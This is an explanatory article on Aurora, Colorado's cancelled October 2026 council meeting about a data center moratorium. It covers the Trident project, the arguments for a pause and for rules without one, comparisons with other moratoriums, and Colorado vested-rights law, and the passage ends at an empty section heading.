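# The cancelled Aurora, Colorado council meeting on a data center moratorium, October 2026

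## The cancelled meeting and what led to it

In October 2026 Mike Coffman, the mayor of Aurora, Colorado, called a special city council meeting to reconsider a moratorium on new data centers. He cancelled the meeting within days because he did not expect the moratorium to pass. Aurora is a large city on the eastern side of Denver. The dispute was over Trident, a two-building data center that Vantage Data Centers proposed to build at Windler, in the city's northeast. Many nearby residents wanted the city to stop it. Coffman had voted against a moratorium in August but supported one by October.

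On Thursday, October 15, McKenna Harford, a staff writer at the local newspaper Sentinel Colorado, reported the mayor's call for a special meeting in *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium* (2026). The article recalled that Councilmember Amy Wiles had proposed a pause in development so that the city could write new policies. Four days later, Harford's *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes* (2026) reported the cancellation and quoted the mayor's explanation: "Without their votes, the passage of an indefinite data center moratorium is unlikely."

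It is unclear when the meeting was to take place, what text the members would have voted on, or whom Coffman meant by "their". The delay was short. The council rejected a moratorium on October 26 while residents called out "shame" (Harford, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*, 2026). It passed one on November 23 that runs through September 2027 (Harford, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*, 2026).

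### Data centers and moratoriums

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run programs for people elsewhere. Social media, cloud storage, financial transactions and artificial intelligence all depend on data centers, Sentinel Colorado reported in its coverage of a town hall that Wiles held in June 2026. Aurora had nine at the time, the oldest dating from the 1990s, and City Manager Jason Batchelor counted five more at various stages of the city's development process.

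AI has led developers to seek larger data centers. Training a large model keeps thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and serving the model to the public takes more chips around the clock. Wilson (2026), in *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data center development*, describes a nationwide race to develop large data centers for the AI boom. The industry usually compares sites in megawatts, a measure of how much electricity a site can draw at any one moment. Aurora's largest data center, which QTS Data Centers runs on Gun Club Road, has a capacity of 160 megawatts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Coloradans Should Require Data Center Measurements They Can Trust*, 100 megawatts is enough for more than 105,000 Colorado households. At full draw, the QTS site would therefore use about as much electricity as 168,000 households.

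Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but consumes water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water, so it needs far less, but it uses more power. Michael Grassmick, a vice president at QTS, described the choice to the June town hall as a trade-off between water and power. Much of the argument in Aurora over what new rules should require concerns this choice, since a city in a drought and a household worried about its electricity bill might pick different systems.

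A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to accepting or approving applications for one kind of development. Cities use the time to write development standards, the permanent rules on where and how data centers may be built, such as zoning, cooling and noise limits. Neighboring Denver, for example, already has 50 data centers and has halted new ones until May 21, 2027, and in August its leaders announced a working group of utilities, labor, industry, advocacy groups and residents to recommend policies before that date, according to Axios' *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (2026). Aurora, Illinois, imposed a 180-day moratorium, and its council then approved permanent rules in March 2026, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations* (2026). Wiles told the June town hall that she was looking to the Illinois city for good practice, so the two Auroras are easy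 to confuse.

Both of those halts had an end date, but the moratorium Coffman wanted in October was indefinite. A developer waiting to apply would not know how long the wait would be, and the council would have no deadline for finishing its rules. Residents who distrust the rule-writing process may like that the moratorium has no end date.

### The council and the mayor

Aurora's council has ten members (City of Aurora, 2026). The city charter makes the mayor's job full-time, and Mayor Mike Coffman's term runs until November 2027 (City of Aurora, *Mayor Mike Coffman*). He previously served in both houses of the Colorado legislature, as state treasurer and secretary of state, and in the U.S. House of Representatives. The city also has a manager, Batchelor, whose staff do much of the drafting of rules the council votes on.

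The mayor can vote on at least some matters. When the council settled its data center policy in August, all ten members and Mayor Coffman voted on two questions, and Coffman's vote decided the closer one.

A special meeting is a council meeting held outside the regular schedule for a stated purpose. Coffman appears to have called and cancelled this one on his own initiative, though it has not been possible to establish who may do either under the charter. A special meeting lets a mayor get a vote sooner, but if the only item on the agenda is going to fail, the mayor will be defeated in public at a meeting with no other business.

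### Trident

The fullest description of the project is in an industry directory, Baxtel's *Vantage*. It lists two two-story buildings totaling about 860,000 square feet on a 108-acre lot at 23001 East 48th Avenue, with 2028 as the planned year. Vantage owns the site's first building, which the directory calls CO21, and Xcel Energy would supply the power. The city's file number for the site plan is DA-1707-46.

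A site plan is the detailed drawing of a project that the city must approve before it issues building permits. According to Baxtel, Trident's site plan was still in review in October 2026. That made it a pending application, meaning one that a developer has filed but the city has not decided by the time a new rule takes effect. Much of the later legal argument depends on that status.

Residents would have wanted to know the power demand and the distance from the buildings to the nearest home. Neither could be established from a city document. Floor area is a poor guide to power demand because operators can install equipment at very different densities in the same room. The size of the lot helps a little in estimating the distance. If the two floors of each building are equal, the buildings would cover about ten acres, less than a tenth of the 108-acre lot. If the lot were square, each side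 would measure roughly 2,170 feet. Vantage could therefore have placed the buildings close to a boundary or far from it.

Aurora's zoning already kept data centers out of residential areas. Sentinel Colorado reported in its town hall coverage that the city permits them in industrial zones, airport districts and mixed-use office-industrial zones. In certain other mixed-use zones, a developer can seek a conditional use, which requires public hearings and leaves the final decision to the council. It is unclear which route Trident was following. This zoning does not keep data centers away from the edges of neighborhoods. In June, three months before the protest over Trident, Wiles told the town hall that the city needed "a neighborhood buffer" so that nobody could build a data center right beside people's homes.

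Vantage eventually gave up the site over concerns about nearby neighborhoods, according to Harford (2026) in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*. The plan was still active when Coffman called his meeting in mid-October.

### From August to October

Aurora was arguing about data centers before the argument over Trident began. About 80 residents and officials came to Wiles's session in June. Axios' *Aurora mulls data center limits* (2026) describes the debate as a proxy for wider worries about AI, from lost jobs to utility costs. It quotes Paige Dayton, 20, who said that people Dayton's age were out of work or wondering how to get into industries "where AI is taking over", and that AI could not expand if nobody built the data centers. At that point, Wiles had considered proposing a moratorium but had decided that targeted rules would deal better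 with the location and effects of data centers.

By August, Wiles had changed her mind. On August 10, the council rejected her resolution to pause data center development while the city wrote its rules. The vote was six to five, with Coffman breaking the tie.

Sentinel Colorado reported after the vote that Coffman based his choice on speed, citing the 30-day timeline in a rival resolution from Councilmember Curtis Gardner, which called for new rules without a pause. (The city manager ultimately had 35 days to bring back recommendations.) Coffman did not oppose regulation. Denver7, a Denver television station, reported that he closed the August meeting by reminding members that the public had to be involved. When the council began work on the rules, he argued for stricter distinctions than some colleagues wanted. A later Denver7 report quotes him asking why Aurora "wouldn't want different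 standards for different sizes" of data center.

But under Gardner's approach, the new rules would apply only to future data centers, not to those already in the city's development process. Even strict standards would not help people who objected to a project already under review, and this limit became important in the fall.

Those people came to the council on Monday, September 28. Harford (2026), in *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents*, connects the protest with Windler and two neighborhoods in the same part of the metropolitan area, Green Valley Ranch and The Reserve. One speaker reminded the members that they too would retire one day and added, "I certainly hope you're not betrayed by developers and government officials." The remark suggests that the speaker had settled in the area for retirement and felt misled about what would be built nearby.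 Someone who feels betrayed over the choice of site is likely to want a different site rather than better cooling or a lower noise limit, though one remark cannot represent the whole crowd.

A week later, on October 5, Coffman took the residents' side. He wanted to halt Trident "regardless of the litigation risk that the city may face", as Harford reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* (2026). The risk was that the developer might sue, possibly claiming a vested right, which is a legal right to build under the rules that applied at an earlier date.

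Public pressure is the most likely reason Coffman changed his position. He made his statement only seven days after the protest, and Harford's headline presents it as following the "public backlash". He may also have lost patience with the resolution he had backed. In August he had chosen Gardner's resolution because it promised rules quickly, but the rules were evidently still unfinished in the second half of October, when Vantage was asking Aurora to hold off on them while it looked for another site (Harford, 2026, *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*). Both explanations could be true, and none of Coffman's public remarks quoted in that autumn's coverage shows which is right.

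How far Coffman moved depends on what he had voted down in August, and the two news organizations differ on that. Denver7 said Wiles's pause would have lasted six months. Sentinel Colorado said it was indefinite, and that a separate plan for a six-month moratorium had been taken off the agenda at the start of the meeting. The Sentinel's version is more convincing because it also accounts for the six-month figure. If it is right, Coffman was asking the council in October for much the same thing he had helped to defeat ten weeks earlier, whereas if Denver7 is right, he was asking for more.

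On October 5 the mayor wanted to stop one project, Trident's. The indefinite moratorium he chose on October 15 would have stopped applications from every data center developer, including those whose sites nobody objected to, and it might not have stopped Trident, which had already applied. A council member could want to stop Trident's project, as the mayor did, and still vote against the moratorium.

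That may be part of the reason Coffman could not find the votes, but the count is still odd. If everyone else had voted as they did in August, his support would have given a moratorium a six-to-five majority, yet he evidently thought he did not have enough votes. Perhaps someone who had backed the pause in August disliked the October version or could not attend, in which case "their votes" meant those of Wiles's former allies. Or perhaps the measure needed more than a simple majority, and Coffman meant the members who had opposed the pause with him in August and would not change their position.

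## The case for a moratorium

The main argument for a moratorium is that it keeps out new applications while the council writes rules for data centers. Researching, drafting and passing those rules takes months. A city often has to judge an application by the rules that applied when the developer filed it, so a data center proposed during those months may escape the new rules and then stand for decades.

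Neighboring Denver had an example of what can happen without a moratorium. CoreSite, a data center operator, was building close to homes in the Elyria-Swansea neighborhood when Denver still had no zoning category for data centers. Axios' *Why Denver's considering a data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the city had approved the first phase, a 180,000-square-foot building, as a "wholesale trade or storage" facility. In May 2026, after more than two hours of testimony from neighbors, council president Amanda Sandoval apologized to them, saying, "That was a misstep," according to Denver7. The moratorium that Denver's council passed that night halted the project's later phases but not the first building, which was due to be finished that summer.

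### Wiles's six-month pause

Amy Wiles, who represents Ward II on Aurora's fast-growing eastern side, where open land attracts developers, came to the idea of a moratorium slowly. By June 2026 she had received many emails calling for one, and she responded by organizing the June 29 town hall before proposing any restriction. She told Denver7 that "we don't want to hear a year from now" that residents had no chance to speak. She had toured the QTS campus in her ward that month. Axios reported that she admitted at the town hall that she had not known "the cloud" was a set of buildings, and added "shame on me for not knowing that". The admission helps her case because if the member whose ward contains the city's largest data center was still learning the basics in June, her colleagues probably needed time too.

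In August, Wiles proposed stopping new data centers for six months while the city wrote its rules. According to Sentinel Colorado, her resolution named a ban on evaporative cooling and a set of land use rules, including setbacks, which are minimum distances between a development and its neighbors. She also had limits on noise and building size in mind. Aurora already confined data centers to certain zones, but Wiles objected that some of those zones "are right up against neighborhoods". She called the matter "fairly time-sensitive" and took it straight to the full council.

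Wiles chose six months as a compromise between people who opposed any moratorium and people who wanted a ban. The newspaper paraphrased her as preferring new rules to a ban "at this point in time". Her proposed moratorium would have exempted every data center already in the city's development process.

After losing the vote, Wiles explained her reasons more fully to the Center Square, a news service. Its article *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* quotes her as wanting time to study best practices, listen to residents and gain "enough knowledge to make educated decisions". She would also have supported a cost-benefit analysis comparing a data center's economic benefits with its demands for water, energy and infrastructure. A pause would give the city time to design such an analysis.

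Her second reason was distrust of the council majority. She expected it to write rules that would "favor large business over community concerns", and she doubted that it would require larger setbacks or public reporting of energy and water use. This is a weaker argument for a pause, because the same majority would still have written the rules at the end of the six months, although residents would have had longer to organize and press members before the vote.

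### The residents and the mayor

Residents of northeast Aurora had a more immediate complaint. On the day of the September protest against Trident, *Aurora neighbors plan to flood City Council Monday* (Harford, 2026) quoted Ray Czaplewski as saying, "We were blindsided by it." It is unclear what formal demands the residents' group, Join Unite, made to the city, or whether it had a position on a moratorium's length.

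At least some of the neighbors wanted distance from data centers, and Gary Zimmerman said so most clearly. When the council rejected a moratorium on October 26, he told the members, "We needed this moratorium and you all failed us," and neighbors cheered, Harford reported. In December, he told the local news site Focal News that rules to protect the air and other things were necessary, "but distance is what we need" (*Aurora Council Weighs 750-Foot Buffer for Data Centers*, 2026). Zimmerman uses artificial intelligence and does not oppose data centers in principle, but he wants them far from homes and hospitals.

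Coffman joined the supporters in October. On October 22, after Vantage had asked the city to hold off, Harford quoted a statement, most likely the mayor's, that rejected "any delays in either enacting an indefinite moratorium on new data centers" or adopting rules. The aim was to ensure that "we never have another Trident situation again". In the statement, the moratorium and the rules are parts of one plan, so Coffman probably meant the moratorium to last until the rules existed, even though it had no end date.

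So the supporters were asking for three different things, and a reason for one of them is not always a reason for the others.

A six-month moratorium makes sense if the council can finish its rules in about that time and if developers deserve to know when they can apply again, but it could expire before the rules are finished. An indefinite moratorium that ends when the rules pass avoids that risk, and it makes sense if the drafting time is impossible to predict. However, a council that is content with the moratorium could leave the rules unfinished.

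The argument for halting only Trident is that its site was wrong, and a person can believe that without six months of research into best practices. A resident who believed it would also have gained little from Wiles's pause if the pause exempted the project next door.

### Moratoriums elsewhere in Colorado

When Aurora's council voted in August, at least eight other local governments in Colorado had moratoriums. Most of the details below come from Wilson, who surveyed them that month.

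Denver's moratorium is the best known. The council unanimously passed the one-year measure on May 18, and the working group it created will study noise, air pollution, energy use and zoning. The Downtown Denver Partnership, a business group, stayed neutral on the bill but called a pause before writing rules "the reasonable approach", Denver7 reported. Some residents thought the moratorium was too weak. Jesus Loaiza said that "a pause is not enough" and urged the council to go straight to a ban.

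Data center rules take months to write partly because governments have to define what counts as a data center. In Jefferson County, west of Denver, the zoning policy did not clearly define the term, and its closest definition was almost 50 years old. The county commissioners extended their moratorium in May until the following March. Catharine Nakai, a Woodland Park council member, worried that a careless ordinance could stop a Walmart or a Safeway from having a server room. Broomfield avoided part of the problem by applying its moratorium only to data centers that use 10 megawatts or more.

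The moratoriums vary widely in length. Monument chose six months, and Boulder County stopped taking applications for up to six months while it changed its land use code, according to Boulder County's *Data Centers and Detention Centers* (2026). Broomfield and Woodland Park chose 18 months. Lochbuie, a small town northeast of Denver, chose five years, the longest in the state. Its mayor, Jamie Jeffery, wanted to show that data centers are "not something we'll rush into" and to give all residents time to be heard. Five years is far more than a town needs to draft an ordinance, so Lochbuie's moratorium looks more like a temporary ban than a planning pause. That makes it a poor precedent for Wiles's proposal, though a better one for people who wanted to keep data centers out.

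These cases make it hard to call a moratorium an extreme measure. Woodland Park and Monument are in conservative counties, and no one voted against Denver's moratorium. The cases are weaker evidence on whether moratoriums work, because most of these governments had not yet finished their rules. One exception is Logan County, in northeastern Colorado, which lifted its moratorium in February 2026 after adopting rules for data centers, battery storage and large solar projects, according to *What triggered Denver's moratorium?* (2026) in the energy newsletter Big Pivots.

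### Aurora, Illinois

The best-documented finished case is Aurora, Illinois, the Chicago suburb that Wiles cited. The city had several data centers and had received dozens of complaints from neighbors about noise, emissions and vibration. Its code treated data centers as warehouses and had no standards written for them. At a special meeting on September 25, 2025, its council voted 10–1 to approve a 180-day moratorium on new data centers and warehouses. The Voice's *Aurora City Council approves six-month data center moratorium* reported that Fifth Ward Alderman Carl Franco cast the only vote against it.

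The moratorium did not apply to routine repairs or to projects whose developers had already filed complete applications. Developers could still ask the city to process a new application, on condition that the project complied with whatever rules came later, according to The Real Deal (2025), a real estate news outlet. The moratorium also allowed appeals for hardship. The conditional route handles the timing problem well because it lets a developer start the paperwork without locking in the old rules, even if the city finishes drafting the new ones late.

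The council also set an interim deadline, giving staff three months to report their findings and recommendations to two committees. A task force of senior officials in zoning, sustainability and law did the drafting, and the city held public meetings and ran a survey.

Even so, the city nearly ran out of time. The moratorium was due to expire on March 23, 2026, the day before the council's vote, so staff used a one-time 30-day extension, according to the Illinois City of Aurora's *City Council Approves Regulations on Data Centers* (2026). If the council did not act, new data centers would again face "no requirements, no public input" and no council vote, according to a staff presentation from the week before (City of Aurora, 2026). Anyone who prefers an indefinite moratorium to a fixed one can cite how close the city came to missing the deadline, but a supporter of a fixed term can reply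 that the approaching deadline got the rules passed and that a short extension was enough to cover the risk.

Under the new rules in Aurora, Illinois, every new data center needs a public hearing and the council's approval, and the developer must submit studies of water, energy and sound. The city bans evaporative cooling and small nuclear reactors at the sites and limits noise, vibration, and energy and water use. A new data center must have either on-site renewable power equal to 25 percent of its peak load or batteries that can carry half the load for 15 minutes. Existing data centers must report their energy and water use every year and test their noise, so the new rules apply to some buildings that the pause did not.

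The distance requirements are the most restrictive part of the rules. The Real Deal's *Aurora passes stringent rules on future data center developments* reported that chillers and generators on the ground must be 1,000 feet from homes, schools and hospitals. Rooftop chillers must be 1,500 feet away, and rooftop generators are banned. John Curley, the city's zoning administrator, said that very few remaining parcels could meet these distances unless developers tore down existing buildings. A council can therefore use a pause to write rules that nearly amount to a ban. Zimmerman might welcome that outcome, but developers would have reason to doubt any promise that a moratorium is only meant to allow time to think.

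The Illinois case supports Wiles's main point, because six months and one short extension were enough to produce a full set of rules. But the comparison is imperfect, because Aurora, Illinois, started with almost no such rules, while Aurora, Colorado, already had zoning limits for data centers, a guide for large water users and general noise limits for businesses. A project that applied while the Colorado city was drafting new rules would have avoided them but still been subject to the existing ones.

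### Does a pause speed up the rules?

Larimer County, in northern Colorado, is the main evidence that it may not. The commissioners adopted a moratorium on January 27, 2026, extended it in February to August 25, and extended it again in July to February 25, 2027. According to Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*, the land use code still did not define data centers or set rules for them. If the moratorium runs to its current end date, it will have lasted almost 13 months, more than twice as long as the Illinois city needed.

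Larimer County may be slow because little depends on its speed. No developer had applied to build on a specific site there, so unlike in Aurora, no company was waiting for an answer and no neighborhood was facing a project. But the county's record shows that commissioners can easily extend a temporary moratorium, so one announced as six months may last longer.

Aurora was also slow to write rules without a pause. On August 10, the council chose to write them without a moratorium, and City Manager Jason Batchelor thought the final vote might come in late September or early October. On December 7, 17 weeks after that decision and two weeks after the council had passed a moratorium after all, members were still due to consider how far data centers should be from residential land. Seventeen weeks is less than the 180 days in Illinois, so the delay does not prove that a pause would have been faster,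 but it supports the moratorium supporters' premise that rules take months, even when a city expects to finish them in weeks.

Supporters respond to the Larimer example by arguing that a pause reduces the harm from delays, even if it doesn't shorten them. While Larimer's staff fell behind, no developer could file under the old code. In Aurora, Microsoft filed an application just before the November moratorium took effect. A six-month pause adopted on August 10 would have lasted until about February 10, 2027, and blocked that application.

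This reply is persuasive, and it moves the disagreement to who should bear the burden of slow drafting. Without a pause, slow drafting harms the people who live near new sites, and it may even benefit a developer with land ready. A pause shifts the burden to developers, including those whose sites would have bothered nobody. Developers then have more reason than residents to press the council to finish, because the moratorium already gives residents most of what they want.

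A moratorium also has to take effect quickly. Denver announced its plan on February 23 and its council voted on May 18, which gave developers 12 weeks to apply first. Wiles went straight to Aurora's council in August, which would have kept that interval short if the council had approved the moratorium. After the council voted no, the public debate continued for another 15 weeks, and any developer following it knew a moratorium might be coming.

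## The case for new rules without a pause

Opponents of a moratorium thought Aurora could write binding rules quickly enough that a pause would add little. Neither Amy Wiles's resolution nor its rival affected projects already in the city's development process, so a pause could affect only applications filed between the vote and the day the new rules took effect. If the rules took a month or two, developers might file one application or none, and any project they proposed would still have to meet Aurora's existing limits on zoning, water and noise.

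A moratorium stops every developer, including one with a remote site and closed-loop cooling, whereas a minimum distance from homes stops only the projects that are too close. The city needs new rules even if it adopts a moratorium, because the moratorium will end. Wilson quotes Kyle Brown, a Democratic state representative who sponsored a failed data center bill in 2026, as asking what governments should do once their moratoriums run out. Brown was arguing for statewide minimum standards and did not object to local moratoriums, but his question applies to any city that adopts one.

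Developers might also sue or go elsewhere. Mayor Mike Coffman acknowledged the "litigation risk" in October, but he was talking about halting Trident. A company with a project under review probably has more grounds to sue than one that has not applied. Dan Diorio, a vice president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Wilson's outlet in a statement that moratoriums discourage investment and signal to the industry that a place is "closed for business". He wanted local leaders to work with the industry on "reasonable regulatory frameworks" instead.

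The coalition has an obvious interest in that view, and a small piece of evidence from Aurora counts against it. Microsoft applied to build a data center there in October, the same month the mayor was publicly seeking an indefinite moratorium. The prospect of a moratorium did not deter Microsoft and may have sped up its application. An actual moratorium might still deter developers who have not yet bought land.

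### Gardner's resolution

Councilmember Curtis Gardner offered his resolution as an alternative to Wiles's, and the council passed it seven to four on August 10. According to Sentinel Colorado, it named two measures: a ban on evaporative cooling, and a requirement for setbacks and landscape buffers (planted strips that screen a building from its neighbors) in certain areas, such as mixed-use developments. City Manager Jason Batchelor could recommend further rules and had 35 days to report back.

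Wiles's resolution also called for setbacks and buffers and would have required developers to seek special or conditional use permits. So the two sides agreed on much of what the rules should contain, and the main question was whether the city should accept applications while it wrote the rules. The vote counts imply that Gianina Horton supported both the pause and Gardner's resolution, so at least one member evidently saw no conflict between the two approaches.

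The 35 days ended on September 14, the manager's deadline for recommendations. The council had no deadline to adopt anything. Denver7 described the period more loosely, as time for the members to work through the proposals. Coffman said he chose Gardner's approach because of the short timeline, so he at least seems to have expected rules soon.

### The members' reasons

Gardner said he looked forward to "appropriate safeguards, both for residents and businesses that operate within the city", Sentinel Colorado reported. He presented the resolution as a balance between residents' concerns and companies' freedom to operate.

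The other four members who voted against the pause were Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson. Sentinel Colorado reported that some unnamed opponents mentioned the revenue that data centers bring and did not want to drive business away. The Center Square asked the whole council for interviews in late August, and only Wiles responded. The personal reasons that the four gave in August could not be established, and they may have had better arguments than those the press reported.

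It is also unclear whether any builder, union or business group spoke against a pause at an Aurora meeting. The public commenters Sentinel Colorado described on August 10 favored Wiles's broader rules. Andrew Holder, who handles local government relations for Xcel Energy in Colorado, told Denver7 that the utility was "really just listening" and supporting its local government partners.

One resident, Makenna Green, came closer to the majority's view. She told Denver7 that "as they get built, we learn a little bit more and more", which is a reason to let a city improve its rules through experience. But she also warned against a "rush into building", a concern that supporters of the pause could share.

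### What the council had finished

By August 27, members had advanced rules on data centers' water use and their locations near neighborhoods (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers advance rules on data center water use and locations*). The cooling ban was due for a vote on September 14.

Denver7's *Aurora city council takes first steps toward data center regulations* described a split over whether large and small data centers should face different standards. Coffman favored separate standards. Horton wanted the city to look more closely at noise, and argued that it should do its "due diligence" even if that was costly.

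On September 14, the 35-day deadline, the council passed one of the two measures in Gardner's resolution, the cooling ban for future data centers. It did not settle the other, the setbacks, because members were still divided over specific distances from homes, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026).

That measure may have changed little. Marshall Brown, the general manager of Aurora Water, had said in early summer that the city's standards already "effectively" prohibited data centers that rely heavily on evaporative cooling, Axios reported. If Brown was right, the ban mostly turned an existing practice into a clearer rule. That has some value, since a developer can read a ban before buying land, but the neighbors of Trident were asking for distance instead.

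Little had changed when Coffman called his special meeting on October 15. Aurora had a cooling ban but, as far as can be established, no new rule on distance. A week later, a statement that was probably the mayor's still described "adopting the necessary regulations" as something the council had yet to do.

Why did the setbacks take so much longer? A council can answer the cooling question with a yes or a no, but a setback needs a number, and small changes in the number matter a great deal to both sides. The council eventually debated 750 feet and half a mile (2,640 feet). Gary Zimmerman told the members in December that moving equipment from the shorter distance to the longer one would cut its noise by about 11 decibels, which people hear as roughly half the volume. The arithmetic is sound for a single source over open ground, where noise falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance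 doubles:

20 × log₁₀(2,640 ÷ 750) ≈ 10.9 decibels

A buffer's area grows with the square of its distance, so a half-mile buffer around a single house covers about 12 times as much land as a 750-foot one. A council member had good reason to resist the larger buffer if worried about driving business away, or to insist on it if worried about noise.

The council majority was still adding rules without a moratorium in November. Harford (2026) reported on November 10, in *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*, that the council had advanced a ban on tax incentives for data centers while another attempt at a moratorium failed. Councilmember Alison Coombs pointed out that the council could already vote on each incentive, so this rule, too, may have added little to the city's powers.

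Two days after the council passed a moratorium on November 23, the details of the remaining rules were still not final and the city had announced no timeline, according to *Aurora City Council Weighs New Data Center Rules After Vantage Withdraws Plans* (2026) in The Denver Focal, the Denver edition of Focal News.

On December 7, the council unanimously advanced Wiles's proposal to keep large data centers at least 750 feet from residential zones, according to The Denver Focal's *Aurora Council Advances 750-Foot Buffer Between Large Data Centers and Homes* (2026). Developers would need conditional-use approval to build between 750 feet and half a mile from those zones. It is unclear how large a data center has to be for the rule to apply. The final vote was due two weeks later, and the rule would take effect 30 days after that.

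On that schedule, the setback would take effect around January 20, 2027, more than five months after the council passed Gardner's resolution. A six-month pause starting the same night would have expired about three weeks after that date. The claim that new rules would be quick was therefore right about cooling but wrong about the setback, and Wiles's estimate of how long the city would need was close to right.

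The delay gave Microsoft time to apply before there was any new setback. The company submitted its application in October and revised it on November 20, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). The application is for a building of about 385,000 square feet near 56th Avenue and E-470, in the same part of the city as Trident. The cooling ban may cover it, depending on when the ban took effect. Opponents of a pause had to assume that applications like this would be rare.

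Gardner's supporters can still fairly reply that disagreement among the members held up the setbacks, since the city had given them proposals within about two weeks. Six months of research into best practices might not have ended that disagreement, and members might even have felt less urgency during a pause. However, the unanimous vote on December 7 came two weeks after a moratorium began, which is evidence against the idea that a pause makes a council idle. Vantage had also given up the Trident site by then, so members could agree on a distance without deciding that project's fate.

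In August, Wiles doubted that the majority would accept larger setbacks, but in December every member who voted supported hers. Months of protest came between, so it's hard to say whether the same majority would have agreed to 750 feet in September.

### Permanent rules in Boulder County and Longmont

Other Colorado governments have passed permanent limits far stricter than Aurora's. Those limits are evidence for Gardner's approach only if the governments passed them without a pause first.

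Boulder County's commissioners approved their data center rules on November 10, 2026, during a six-month moratorium. The county's *DC-26-0003*, the page for the code change, shows that the moratorium had been in force since June 2. The rules ban any data center whose computing equipment uses more than 50 kilowatts, down from the 75 kilowatts staff had first proposed. They allow smaller data centers only in two kinds of industrial zone and after a special review.

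A 50-kilowatt limit is close to a total ban. Fifty kilowatts is enough for about 50 homes, by the Federation of American Scientists' power-to-household ratio, and the QTS site in Aurora has 3,200 times that capacity. The county's experience supports Wiles's side of the argument. Its commissioners needed 161 days to agree on rules and finished about three weeks before their moratorium was due to expire. No applications could come in while they drafted the rules.

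Boulder County's method could still interest people who want rules without a pause. The county put its power limit in its land use code, as a rule about what an owner may build. Denver7 reported that Aurora has no authority over energy impacts, which fall to Xcel and the state's Public Utilities Commission. But Aurora might be able to use its own land use code to limit the size of data centers without regulating electricity.

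Longmont, a city north of Denver, is a much better example for Gardner. Councilmember Matthew Popkin proposed a ban on the largest data centers in April 2026. On May 5 the council told staff to prepare the rules, and on June 9 it passed them, according to the City of Longmont's *Development Code Updates*. That took 35 days, the same time Aurora gave its city manager. Longmont's timeline lists no moratorium, and Wilson's survey of Colorado moratoriums does not include one there.

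Longmont's council banned data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. Later phases count toward the total, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by starting small. The council also approved standards for smaller data centers, including rules on energy efficiency, cooling, noise and lighting, and restricted them to certain employment zones. A smaller data center may not use more water than the property's existing water rights allow.

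The exact cap is less clear. Denver7's *Longmont bans hyperscale data centers amid concerns about energy and water use* gives it as 100 megawatts or 5 percent of the region's grid capacity, whichever is lower. KUNC's *Why Longmont leaders said no to massive data centers in town* (2026), from a northern Colorado public radio station, puts the 5 percent at about 70 megawatts and describes it as a share of the city's available power. That figure makes sense only for the regional grid, because it implies a total of 1,400 megawatts. Darrell Hahn, the city's electric utilities director, told Denver7 that 100 megawatts was about half of Longmont's peak load on a hot summer day. The 160-megawatt QTS site would be illegal under either version of the cap.

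The ordinance passed six to one. Diane Crist, who voted against it, called it "half-baked" and wanted to postpone it until the council had more specific information about the resources that data centers use. Wiles made much the same complaint about legislating before doing the research, which is the main risk of moving as fast as Longmont did.

Longmont showed that a council can write substantial rules in five weeks without a pause, but its council had an easier job than Aurora's. KUNC reported that nobody had proposed a data center of the banned size in Longmont, so the council was not deciding on a project that a company had already designed or that neighbors were fighting. Longmont's standards also set no minimum distance from homes, the one item that Aurora's council could not agree on. Aurora had five data centers in its development process by June, and any minimum distance would affect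 what developers could do with land they already owned.

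## Whether a moratorium could have stopped Trident

A moratorium probably would not have stopped Trident if Vantage had been willing to go to court. Under Colorado law, a city generally has to judge a project by the rules in force when the developer applied, and Trident's site plan was already under review when Mayor Mike Coffman called his special meeting. The city had some counterarguments, but no court considered them because Vantage gave up the site.

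It is unclear what legal advice the council had. If Aurora's city attorney wrote an opinion on whether a moratorium could reach Trident, the city does not appear to have published it. Coffman's remark on October 5 about "litigation risk" suggests he had heard some warning.

### Approved projects and pending ones

A city can usually change its zoning even if an owner bought land with the old zoning in mind. Vested rights are the main limit on that power. *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law* (Levy, 1999) describes the older, judge-made rule, which lets landowners finish a project despite new rules if they have taken substantial steps. Colorado's legislature added a vested rights statute in 1987 and overhauled it in 1999 in a compromise between homebuilders and local governments.

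The statute gives the most protection to approved projects. Under Section 24-68-103 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a right vests when a local government approves a "site specific development plan" after giving notice and holding a public hearing. Zoning alone does not create a vested right, so Vantage could not have relied on the zoning at Windler, even if it allowed data centers.

Once a right has vested, Section 24-68-105 of the Colorado Revised Statutes bars the local government from imposing a moratorium on the project or otherwise delaying it, unless the owner consents. The law makes an exception for serious hazards at or near the site that nobody could reasonably have discovered before the approval. The government can also stop the project by paying what the developer has spent since the approval on things like site preparation, financing fees and consultants, with interest. It does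 not have to pay for any fall in the land's value.

A project with a vested right must still obey rules that apply to all property, such as building and fire codes. A citywide noise limit might therefore apply to an approved data center, but a new minimum-distance rule written only for data centers would not.

Trident had not reached that stage, so Vantage had no vested right under the statute. It probably had no judge-made right either. Colorado courts generally look for work that an owner did in reliance on a building permit, and Aurora does not issue building permits until it has approved a site plan.

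Vantage's best argument would have come from another part of the same act, section 24-68-102.5, which requires a local government to decide a pending application under the rules in force when the developer submitted it. A moratorium passed in late October would have come after Vantage's application, so Vantage could have asked a court to make the city continue its review. The argument would have been the same for a six-month moratorium as for an indefinite one.

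It is unclear when Vantage filed. Amy Wiles's proposed pause would have kept Trident out only if Vantage filed after August 10. If it filed earlier, the pause would have exempted the project, and the council's August vote against the pause made no difference to Trident.

### The city's possible answers

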